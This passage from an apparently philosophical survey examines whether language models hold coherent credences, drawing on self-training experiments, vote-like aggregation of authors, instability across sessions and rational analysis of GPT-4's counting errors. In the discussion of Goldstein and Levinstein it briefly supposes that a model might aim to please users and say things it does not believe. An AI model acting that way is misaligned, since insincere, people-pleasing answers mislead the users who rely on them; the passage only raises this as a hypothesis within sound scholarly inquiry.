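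The researchers then trained the networks on their own output. At each of 300 steps, a network wrote texts starting from sentences it strongly believed. It then trained on sentences from the texts it rated most probable, mixed with some from the original corpus. This substantially reduced most of the previously common violations. The networks still often gave a conclusion low credence after premises that entailed it, mainly when they had strongly disbelieved the conclusion beforehand.

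Finally, Betz and Richardson introduced a sentence that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. The networks came to believe it fully without becoming much less coherent, as long as they continued to train on their own texts. A Bayesian would also move each of her other credences to its earlier value conditional on the new sentence. The networks moved in that direction, but their conditional credences shifted as well, whereas conditionalisation keeps these fixed. Without self-training, the networks accepted the new sentence but their other credences became much less coherent. Betz and Richardson describe the self-trained networks as "at most, noisy Bayesian agents".

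These experiments show that a network's own inferences can make its credences more coherent, since no step in the loop checks for consistency. But Betz and Richardson designed the loop to imitate someone who starts from firm beliefs, works out their consequences and adopts them, so the improvement is partly due to their design. The test results also need careful interpretation. Even before self-training, the credences in a sentence and its negation summed to about 1, but this is nearly automatic because both come from a single prediction about the same gap. And because Betz and Richardson's texts follow the steps of an argument, the order of sentences carries information. A good predictor might therefore react to the order and fail the test of whether its credences stay the same when the order changes.

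The result also shows that being coherent is different from being subject to a norm of coherence. The paper's orderings were partly random, and nobody chose the texts because they were true. By Hofweber and colleagues' standard, these networks probably have no beliefs, yet self-training made their credences more coherent.

### Whose coherence?

Betz and Richardson suggest that pretraining produces inconsistency because it works like a vote on each sentence. Suppose three authors order three objects as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two place A before B, two place B before C, and two place C before A. These majority views form a cycle, so they are inconsistent even though each author is consistent.

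A network that gave each of these majority claims a probability of 2/3 would still be coherent, because its probabilities are averages over three consistent authors. The claims contradict each other only if we treat every claim with a probability above 1/2 as accepted by one believer. But the network would fail the transitivity test, which multiplies the credences in the two premises and so requires a credence of at least 4/9 that A comes before C, when the three authors' average is 1/3. Betz and Richardson acknowledge that this constraint goes beyond the laws of probability, so some of the violations they counted may not have been incoherent.

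A base model trained on human text predicts many different writers. Hofweber and colleagues argue that people should have coherent beliefs because they learn from one world, which contains no contradictions. Base models learn from texts that contradict one another, so requiring their answers to cohere would conflict with their task. For example, if questions about whether a treatment works appear mostly on its supporters' websites, and questions about whether it is useless appear mostly on its critics', a good predictor may give "yes" a high probability for both. Its probabilities for the texts can still be coherent, even though they don't describe a single point of view.

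Post-training favours one character, the assistant, but its answers still vary with the prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs and desires. They consider the reply that each session produces a separate agent, so the agent playing chess in one session wants to win and has no interest in the poem being written in another. Contradictions between sessions would then be like disagreements between people, and tests like Potash's, which put related questions to a model in separate conversations, would be weaker evidence of irrationality. They also suggest that all the sessions might share a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe. The Minimal Assent Connection would then fail, because it assumes that the answers are sincere.

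Even when the norm applies, incoherent answers are hard to interpret. Before developers train a model to be truthful, it learns from contradictory text, so its later contradictions might be failures of rationality or copies of that text. Hofweber and colleagues propose to separate the two by controlling how incoherent the training text is. In early results from such an experiment, the model's probabilities tracked the degree of incoherence in its data. The researchers think this largely supports the view that rational norms affect models, but a network that had simply learned its data well would show the same pattern.

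### Rational analysis

Researchers can also use rationality to explain what a model does without first deciding whether it has beliefs. In cognitive science, *rational analysis* explains behaviour by finding the problem that shaped a system and working out the best solution to it. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, recommend the method for language models and compare it to explaining bird flight through aerodynamic principles. Researchers studying people have to infer the problem from the environment, but the developers of a base model wrote it down as the training objective.

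Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29. This fits McCoy and colleagues' prediction that models are more accurate when the correct answer is more likely, since 30 is probably more common in text than 29. The model's training objective explains this difference in a way that its ability to count doesn't.

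Ku and colleagues stress that a Bayesian model can be useful even when a network only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, because the differences between the two show which behaviour needs to be explained by the network's internal workings. They use the laws of probability in the same way, as a standard for comparison. They also warn that a system may fail a test because of how the question is worded, not because it lacks the ability.

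In an explanation of this kind, "rational" describes the solution. A bird's wing may come close to the best shape for producing lift, but a wing that produces too much drag has not violated a norm. Likewise, the objective can explain why GPT-4 favours 30 without implying that GPT-4 ought to have done anything. Saying that it ought to be coherent or accurate requires a further premise, such as Hofweber and colleagues' claim that some of its states aim at truth. Rational analysis doesn't count against that premise. Psychologists developed the method to study human beings, who are still answerable for their contradictions when evolution can explain them.
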